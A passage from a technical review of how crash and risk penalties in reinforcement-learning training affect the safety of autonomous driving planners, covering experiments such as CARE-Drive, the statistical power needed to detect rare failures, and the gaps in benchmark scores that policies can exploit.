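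Risk is probability times harm. The cost function gives equal weight to the average risk over everyone involved, the inequality of risk between them, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the policy's own car.

The harm formula comes from a planning algorithm developed in Munich. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute there, reports in its announcement *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that a selfish version of the planner exposed cyclists to more risk than the ethical version did.

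Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested on 75 others. High costs were rare in training, so the full system replayed the moments from which it had most to learn more often. It also had a memory of recent traffic. The table gives the average estimated risk for policies trained with the ethical cost, and for one trained without any harm cost:

| Policy | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
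|---|---|---|
| No harm cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Fixed penalty on harm | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Limit of 0.6, without the extra replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Limit of 0.6, without the memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |

A stricter limit lowered risk, as intended, and the full system did better than the fixed penalty. But the fixed penalty had already achieved almost three-quarters of the reduction in risk. Without the extra replay, the constrained policy was no safer than the one with the fixed penalty. The study also gives results for only one fixed penalty. Since the multiplier settles at a particular value, a fixed penalty of about that size should work about as well. The comparison may therefore mainly show that the fixed penalty was too small.

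With a limit of 0.6, counting everyone's risk also seemed to protect the car itself. The ethical version had a risk to its own car of 0.029, compared with 0.041 for the selfish version. With a limit of 1.0, the selfish version had the lower risk. Li and Okhrin suggest that cooperative driving benefits everyone. A simpler explanation is that the two costs are on different scales, so a limit of 0.6 may be stricter for one than for the other. A constrained policy has no reason to reduce its risk once it is within the limit.

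The risk figures combine all road users, so the evidence about cyclists comes from individual scenes. In one, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue in the oncoming lane. The other policies attempted a close overtake, while the full system stayed behind and kept its estimated risk to others at or below 0.1. In another, the full system moved left to give a cyclist room and slowed for a car that was joining the road. Two of the three other policies hit that car. None of the four published example scenes focuses on a pedestrian. The cost treats all road users alike. Extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists would be easy to add, but Li and Okhrin didn't test it.

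The test also uses the same risk formula as the training, so it can't reveal dangers that the formula misses. A later version of the study adds a more independent measure. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reports 25–45% fewer conflicts at matched rates of task success, across two benchmarks and five training runs, with comfort within 5%.

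### Too few failures to learn from

CVaR discards most of the data, which makes its estimates unreliable. If the developer in the first example tested both policies on another 1,000 scenes, policy A would have no more failures than policy B about one time in eight, by chance. Training is noisier still, because the worst 5% of a batch of 64 scenes is only about three scenes. A policy that fails in 1% of scenes has no failures in 53% of such batches, and training then concentrates on three routine scenes that happened to go slightly worse than the rest.

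One way to deal with the shortage of failures is to produce more of them. Pan and colleagues argue that random sampling may never find a rare disaster, whereas an adversary searches for one. Nie and colleagues also avoid estimating the tail from samples, because they consider only two kinds of attack and can calculate the weights exactly. The regrets and probabilities they use are still uncertain, since the regrets come from only four simulated attempts per scene and the probabilities come from a classifier.

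Replaying rare failures more often is another way to learn more from them, and it made a large difference in Li and Okhrin's results. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues likewise replay informative moments more often because cost signals are scarce. They also assign very low values to unsafe actions so that the policy rarely chooses them, and they report near-maximal safety on driving and other control tasks.

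### Wrong labels and unavoidable crashes

An objective that averages over the worst cases may focus much of the training on scenes where no policy could do better. Suppose an annotation error places a phantom wall across the road in one scene out of 1,000, so that every plan has a loss of 100. The scene adds 0.1 to the average loss over all scenes but 2 to the average over the worst 5%. A crash that no driver could have avoided has the same effect.

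Regret addresses part of this problem by cancelling out the scene's difficulty. If the current policy and the starting policy both hit the phantom wall, their scores are equal and the regret is zero. But an error that affects only some plans can still distort regret. If the label wrongly marks one safe lane as blocked, a policy that learns to use that lane will seem to have become worse.

Regret also doesn't distinguish between avoidable and unavoidable crashes by the starting policy. The policy being trained can still learn from an avoidable crash, but CVaR gives that crash no extra weight. A developer who wants to correct old failures, rather than prevent new ones, would need a better reference, such as the best result that any simulated plan achieves in the scene.

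### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on average cost doesn't limit the cost of any single drive. A policy with a cost of 0 on 99 drives and 60 on the hundredth meets a limit of 0.6. The developer can reduce this problem by putting the limit on CVaR instead. In the example with 1,000 scenes, a limit of 2 on the ordinary average would accept both policies, while a limit of 15 on the average over the worst 5% would reject policy A. This combines the two approaches, but the tail is still hard to estimate, and the limit still guarantees nothing about a particular drive. Such a guarantee would require a check that runs while the car is driving, such as DriveSafer's.

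The policy can also exceed the limit during training, because the multiplier rises only after it has done so, as in the first two updates traced above. This is harmless in a simulator but could cause harm on a road. A more serious problem is that the policy may still exceed the limit when training ends. With a limit of 1.0, only Li and Okhrin's full system learned to meet it in training, and the constrained versions without the extra replay or the memory did not.

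If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward for driving hardly matters, and the car may learn to stay parked. Nie and colleagues prevent this by making the weights for progress and the safety costs add up to 1, so that no multiplier can grow indefinitely. They acknowledge that training then can't guarantee that the policy will meet every limit. The developer therefore has to measure the finished policy's safety costs on new scenes to check whether it does.

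## Testing whether penalties change behaviour in dangerous cases

To find out whether the penalty made a policy safer, a developer can't rely on the finished policy's failure rate alone and has to train the same model with and without the penalty, on the same data and for the same number of updates. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values and other chance elements. The results should list collisions in dangerous scenes separately from the overall average, alongside the car's progress.

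### Changing only the penalty

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robotics study, comes close to this design. It trained a robot to avoid obstacles and raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten seeds at each of the two higher penalties, without changing the rest of the reward. A penalty of 10 cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0%. However, only three of the ten runs at that penalty kept more than 20 millimetres of clearance, and only two still succeeded at least half the time with the largest obstacles. All 30 runs with a graded distance term did both. A developer who trained only one policy per penalty could have reached very different conclusions depending on the seed.

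Tests that count collisions also need to measure progress. In a test on 36 simulated routes, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) removed the progress term from a planner. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, and from 3.18 to 0.79 per kilometre driven, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. The rate per kilometre doesn't reveal this problem, because an overly cautious car may drive only the easier parts of the routes.

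Another safeguard is to include scenes in which stopping is a mistake. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) varies the obstacles so that the car can get through in some versions of a scene and has to stop in others. Its decision accuracy is the average of the share of passable scenes that the policy drives through cleanly and the share of blocked scenes in which it stops, so a policy that always stops gets only 0.5. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving policy, at 0.26.

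### Variation between runs

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) illustrates how much results can vary between seeds. It reports two separate batches of training runs for the same method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. On the easy setting, the share of episodes that ended in a serious failure ranged from 8% to 50% between seeds, and the averages of the two batches still differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. Each run had only 50 test episodes, which adds noise, but at a failure rate of 25% the standard deviation of that noise is about 6 points, too little to explain such a wide range.

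Other systems vary much less between training runs. Three runs of *CLOVER* (2026), a policy that generates and ranks trajectories, had PDM Scores within 0.02 points of each other. Developers therefore have to measure how much both the failures and the average score vary in their own system, since two runs with the same average can fail in different scenes.

The test itself can add randomness. *Beyond Infraction Scores* ran one CARLA scene five times with the same policy and seed, and each run got a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. The noise was therefore concentrated in runs with collisions, which matter most when testing a crash penalty.

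Three seeds give stronger evidence than one, but the evidence is still weak. *MOVER* (2026), which changes how a planner divides its attention between parts of a scene, beat its control on Bench2Drive in all three pairs of runs, by one to five routes out of 220. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three pairs a quarter of the time.

### CARE-Drive's extra safety penalty

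Ma and colleagues ran one of the few driving experiments that change only the penalty. In CARE-Drive, one network corrects the positions in a basic plan and a second corrects the headings, and both learn by comparing eight attempts at each scene. The experiment subtracted this extra cost from the reward:

$$c=(1-\text{NC})+(1-\text{DAC})$$

The penalty is 1 for hitting another vehicle or leaving the drivable area, and 0.5 for hitting a traffic cone. One variant applied these penalties in the last stage of position training, and the other applied them in the last stage of heading training. The control repeated the same stages with the original reward.

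| | Original reward | Penalty in position training | Penalty in heading training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS, 497 validation scenes | 90.675 | 90.819 | 90.949 |
| PDMS, 12,146 test scenes | 88.837 | 88.682 | 88.655 |
| Difference on the test scenes | – | −0.155 | −0.182 |
| Corrected interval | – | −0.383 to 0.078 | −0.379 to 0.014 |
| Mean risk cost per test scene | 0.0567 | 0.0575 | 0.0585 |
| Test scenes with a collision fault | 204 | 208 | 201 |
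| Test scenes with a road fault | 497 | 502 | 522 |

Neither variant reduced the mean risk cost, which the penalty targets. With the penalty in heading training, three fewer scenes had a collision fault, but 25 more had a road fault.

Ma and colleagues widened the intervals because making two comparisons increases the probability of a striking result by chance. Both corrected intervals include zero. Without the correction, the interval for the heading variant runs from −0.354 to −0.012, which would have suggested that the penalty did harm.

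The validation scenes gave the opposite result, with both penalties scoring higher than the control. A developer who relied on those scenes would have adopted the heading penalty, which had the lowest score on the full test. With 497 scenes, one scene changing from zero to 0.9 moves the score by 0.18 points, so the apparent gain of 0.27 points is equivalent to about one and a half such changes.

Ma and colleagues don't report progress separately for the three versions, but the totals allow a rough estimate of how much of each variant's lower PDMS came from faults. The heading variant had 22 more faults than the control. At about 0.9 points each, these account for nearly all of its lower score. The position variant had nine more faults than the control, which account for only about half of its lower score. The rest must come from progress, time-to-collision or comfort, so the position penalty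 may have made the car slightly more cautious without making it safer.

Every version used the same training seed, which is the experiment's one serious weakness. Ma and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the test recordings, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. Another seed could reverse differences this small.

Ma and colleagues also tried basing the example weights on safety. Their usual rule doubles a scene's weight whenever the human's PDMS is higher than the policy's. The alternative doubled it only when the policy had a worse collision or road result than the human. On the 497 validation scenes, the total risk cost was exactly 30 under both rules. The researchers had decided beforehand to continue only if it fell, so they stopped. With so few faults, the test could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth.

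### Why a second penalty may add little

The most likely explanation for these results is that the original reward already penalised dangerous errors severely, because a plan that hits a vehicle or leaves the road gets a PDMS of zero.

In the last stage of position training, a plan that passes every check also earns a bonus for progress. With a progress score of 0.8, its reward is 0.917 plus a bonus of 0.96, or about 1.88. The extra penalty lowers a failed plan's reward from 0 to −1, which widens the gap between the two plans from 1.88 to 2.88. But training then rescales the advantages in each batch, which, as described earlier, can cancel most of the effect of a larger penalty. If failures account for most of the variation, the extra penalty mainly reduces the influence of differences in progress, by about a third.

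The extra penalty also adds almost no information about which plans fail. The only change is that it separates plans with a single fault from plans that both crash and leave the road, all of which previously scored zero.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that training on the Extended PDM Score, which has the same kind of built-in penalty, can give sparse signals and unstable learning. A harsher penalty won't help a policy that fails because it gets too little information.

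The heading variant was also limited because it could turn the car slightly at each waypoint but couldn't move the waypoints. It therefore had little ability to avoid another vehicle, which makes the position variant the fairer test.

CARE-Drive therefore tested a second penalty on top of an existing one, and its results provide little evidence about the value of the first. RAD tested its penalty for hitting moving road users by removing it from the reward, and the policy became no safer than one trained by imitation. *MindDrive* (2025) instead added penalties one at a time, for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. The success rate rose with these additions, and the stop-sign penalty brought a large gain. Because a single infraction makes a route unsuccessful, this is good evidence that a penalty reduces the violation it targets, but weaker evidence about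 crashes.

### Counting rare failures

CARE-Drive's test could have missed the effect of a useful penalty. If the scenes are independent, a count of 204 faults has a standard deviation of about 14, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 20. Chance alone could therefore produce a difference of about ±39. Preventing 30 of the 204 collision faults, or 15%, would fall within that range. For the 497 road faults, the range is about ±61.

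A developer needs about 350 failures from the ordinary policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in failures at the usual 5% significance level. That takes about 21,000 scenes for each version at CARE-Drive's collision rate, and about 3.5 million for a failure that happens once in 10,000 scenes.

A paired comparison, in which both versions drive the same scenes, can detect smaller differences. Scenes in which both fail or both succeed don't affect the difference in failure counts. If there are $m$ scenes in which only one version fails, that difference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m}$ when the penalty has no effect.

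CARE-Drive's heading variant introduced 61 new scenes with a serious fault. The total number of faults rose by 22, so the variant must have removed roughly 39 (a few scenes may have both faults, and some collision faults involve only traffic cones, so this is an estimate). The number of scenes that changed, $m$, is therefore about 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, which means a change within ±20 faults is consistent with chance. In an unpaired comparison of all 701 faults, that range would be ±71. Correcting for two comparisons widens the paired range to about ±22, and the observed increase is right at its edge. The published PDMS intervals are also borderline, so the evidence leans slightly towards harm.

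All these ranges are too narrow because scenes from the same recording aren't independent. NAVSIM's test set contains only 136 recordings, according to *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Ma and colleagues accounted for the dependence between scenes by resampling whole recordings.

*MOVER* also tested a safety loss that penalises coming within 0.2 metres of another road user, added at the same time as a second position loss. In 15,357 checks, collisions fell from 31 to 29 in one version of the planner and from 23 to 18 in another. Neither drop is strong evidence of an effect, since even the study's main comparison, 29 collisions against 18, has a p-value of 0.14. That calculation also assumes that collisions one, two and three seconds into the same plan are independent.

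### When there are no failures

A clean test doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So after zero failures in $n$ trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A policy that completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes without hitting a pedestrian could still hit one on 1.4% of such routes. After 100 clean runs in dangerous scenes, the failure rate could still be 3%.

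Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that developers can't prove a self-driving car is safe through road testing alone before deploying it widely. They put the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at about one per 100,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches this rate would take 300,000 hours of driving without an accident, or about 474,000 hours if one accident occurred.

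Another approach is to model how often hazards occur and how often the car fails to respond properly. Suppose a hazard arises once in 100 hours. To keep accidents from it to at most one per 100,000 hours, the car has to handle at least 999 out of 1,000 of them. A developer could support that claim with 3,000 simulated hazards that the car handles without a failure, but only if they are as difficult as the real ones.

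Some new simulators may be weakest at simulating collisions. Driving world models are generative models that learn from recordings to predict how a scene will develop. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that existing ones are poor at predicting how collisions unfold, because their training data contains so few. A policy may look safe in such a simulator partly because the model rarely predicts a crash.

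### Training on the test score

A policy can also learn to satisfy the test without driving better. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the PDMS that would allow this. They shifted plans sideways into oncoming lanes and kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans that still passed the collision and road checks. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet scored almost the same as the originals.

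They then compared policies before and after optimisation for the PDMS or a similar score. The closed-loop test used 288 scenes, mostly difficult, with replayed traffic and two ways of moving the car. In one, a simulated controller steers a simple model of a vehicle along the plan. In the other, called playback, the car moves to exactly where the plan puts it half a second later. The table gives the change in PDMS:

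| Policy | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

The first four compare imitation with reinforcement learning. TOAD keeps the network fixed and searches for a higher-scoring plan while driving.

With playback, the gain became a loss for three of the five policies. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes instead of 66, but with playback it did so in 111 instead of 26. In an earlier playback test, 83% of its plans after reinforcement learning showed the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to raise the speed intended in the previous one, so the planned braking was repeatedly postponed.

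The controller result is probably more relevant to a real car, which has mass and can't jump to a planned position. But NAVSIM uses the same kind of controller to calculate its score, so these policies may have learned plans that are safe only after that controller has smoothed them. In ReCogDrive's smaller version, for example, reinforcement learning raised the peak planned acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A car with a more responsive controller might follow the rough plan more closely.

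NoRD and TOAD improved in both settings, so optimising a score doesn't always mean exploiting its gaps. The experiment also changed the whole training objective, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the crash penalty.

One remedy is to keep separate scenes for development and for the final test. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* did this for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction. It split the scenes by recording, kept both sets fixed throughout training, and made the pedestrian collision rate the main measure. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that they looked at results on a sample of the test set when they chose some of CARE-Drive's earlier settings. This could inflate all of CARE-Drive's scores, though it matters less for the comparison between penalties.

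### Traffic that doesn't react

NAVSIM's replayed traffic can mask dangerous behaviour as well as cause false collisions. Suppose a recorded driver slowed down to let the human driver merge. In the replay, that driver will also slow down for a policy that merges too aggressively, even if a real driver would not have had time to. Sun and colleagues note that a policy can accelerate when it should give way and still avoid a simulated collision. A crash penalty does not discourage this error, because the simulator never registers a crash.

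Replayed traffic doesn't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of training, however. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's closed-loop score on nuPlan by 3.4 points with replayed traffic and by 6.7 with reactive traffic. Since nuPlan's reactive traffic is simplified too, the best check is to test versions trained with and without the penalty in both kinds of traffic, and to distrust a benefit that appears in only one.

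### WOD-E2E and human ratings

Human judgement can cover dangers that a simulator doesn't model. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, introduced a dataset of 4,021 unusual driving scenes, including flooded roads, animals, and cyclists losing control. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, an automatic search kept about 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers then cut that to 0.03%.

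For each scene, trained raters pick the moment at which the driver has to make a decision and choose three possible five-second trajectories. Each starts with 10 points and loses:

- 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time
- 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving

The raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults, but under the basic rule an unsafe trajectory loses only as much as one that both brakes needlessly and makes poor progress. The PDMS penalises unsafe trajectories far more heavily relative to other faults.

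A policy's plan then gets a Rater Feedback Score based on how close it comes to the three rated trajectories. For a car starting at 40 km/h or more, a plan gets a trajectory's full rating if, three seconds ahead, it is within 1 metre of that trajectory sideways and 4 metres lengthways. Outside that zone the rating shrinks quickly, so a plan 1.5 metres off to the side keeps only 32% of it. The score is calculated from the best match among the three trajectories, averaged over the results at three and five seconds, and raised to 4 if it is lower.

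This fixes one problem with trajectory error by allowing for more than one good plan in a scene, but it doesn't account for the boundary between a safe plan and a collision. If the best-rated trajectory stops 2 metres behind a queue, a plan that runs 3 metres further would hit the last car and could still get full marks.

The minimum score also limits how much a disastrous plan can lower a policy's average. A plan that swerves into oncoming traffic gets 4, and so does a harmless plan that is far from all three rated trajectories. If a policy averages 8, replacing one ordinary plan in a hundred with a disastrous one lowers its average by 0.04 points.

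Xu and colleagues compared ratings with trajectory error for 19 entries to a public competition and found only a mild relationship. WayNet had one of the lowest errors but one of the lower ratings, while HMVLM had a larger error than many entries but a rating near the top. *HERMES* (2026) lists five models on the same test, and four of them are in the same order on both measures. The fifth, Dream-VLA, had the largest five-second error, 4.15 metres, but the second-highest rating. Trajectory error is therefore a useful guide to ratings on this test, but it can be badly wrong for a particular model.

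The ratings can also be used as a training target. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved Poutine's rating more than AutoVLA's. Poutine's reward was the rating itself, while AutoVLA's was based on trajectory error. The two models differ in other ways, so the choice of reward may not explain the result. A better rating also doesn't show that a policy has fewer dangerous failures.

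Sun and colleagues asked about danger more directly. On 151 WOD-E2E scenes, annotators judged whether each plan introduced a threat that the human driver's path did not, using 32 types of unsafe driving:

| Planner | Average error | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (their own copy) | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
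| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Of the three planners, the one with the lowest error added threats most often. But three planners are too few to establish a pattern, and their errors differ by only 7%. Within a single planner's results, larger errors tended to come with more threats.

Highly rated plans were not always safe either. Of the 10% of plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% still added a threat, though this figure is imprecise because 10% of 151 scenes is only about 15. Sun and colleagues asked annotators to flag any plausible threat, so these figures are not crash rates. The three annotators who worked on the project agreed in 79% of cases, but outside annotators were less consistent. A developer who used such labels to test a penalty would have to hide from the annotators which version of the policy produced each plan.

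### What developers disclose

Several companies, including Waymo, Qualcomm, Chery, NIO and Horizon Robotics, have published experiments with safety-weighted training. These research results don't establish which penalties the companies use in cars on the road. Waymo's published work, for instance, includes BC-SAC, a research policy with mixed results, and the point deductions in WOD-E2E, which are used to score plans.

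Nvidia offers tools that let other developers train with such penalties. Its AlpaGym software runs reinforcement learning in closed loop. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes default reward functions and a learned traffic model whose drivers react to the car. An Nvidia developer guide recommends starting with a simple reward that combines progress with penalties for safety-critical failures. Developers can add terms for lane keeping, comfort or distance from a reference path.

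That is advice to users, and Nvidia may train its own models differently. Nvidia says its Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion parameters, was post-trained with reinforcement learning. For the earlier Alpamayo-R1, *Training Cars to Reason* lists the training datasets and reward model as undisclosed. A company's use of reinforcement learning reveals little about how its training treats crashes. To judge that, an outsider would need the relative sizes of the penalties, the share of dangerous scenes in the training data, and results from training without the penalties.

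### Why fleet statistics can't isolate a penalty

Crash statistics from a company's fleet can help show whether its cars are safer than human drivers, but not how much of the difference comes from a training penalty, because there is no matching fleet trained without it. A new software version may change the training data, network, sensor settings and separate safety checks at once. The company may also start driving in new areas, at other times of day or in worse weather.

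A randomised trial could separate these effects. The company would train two versions that differ only in the penalty and assign them at random to cars in the same area. But to detect a 20% reduction in accidents, the trial would again need about 350 accidents with the ordinary version. At one accident per 100,000 hours, each version would need about 35 million hours of driving. The company would also knowingly run a version it suspects is more dangerous.

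A trial could measure near misses and hard braking sooner than accidents because they are much more common. But a crash penalty may change how they relate to accidents. A policy that brakes hard more often could be avoiding more collisions, or it could be reacting to hazards that aren't there and causing rear-end crashes. The company could instead take dangerous moments from its fleet's recordings and run both versions of the policy through them in simulation. This gives a paired comparison in realistic situations without putting anyone at risk, although the result still depends on how accurately the simulator predicts what happens once the car departs from the recording.
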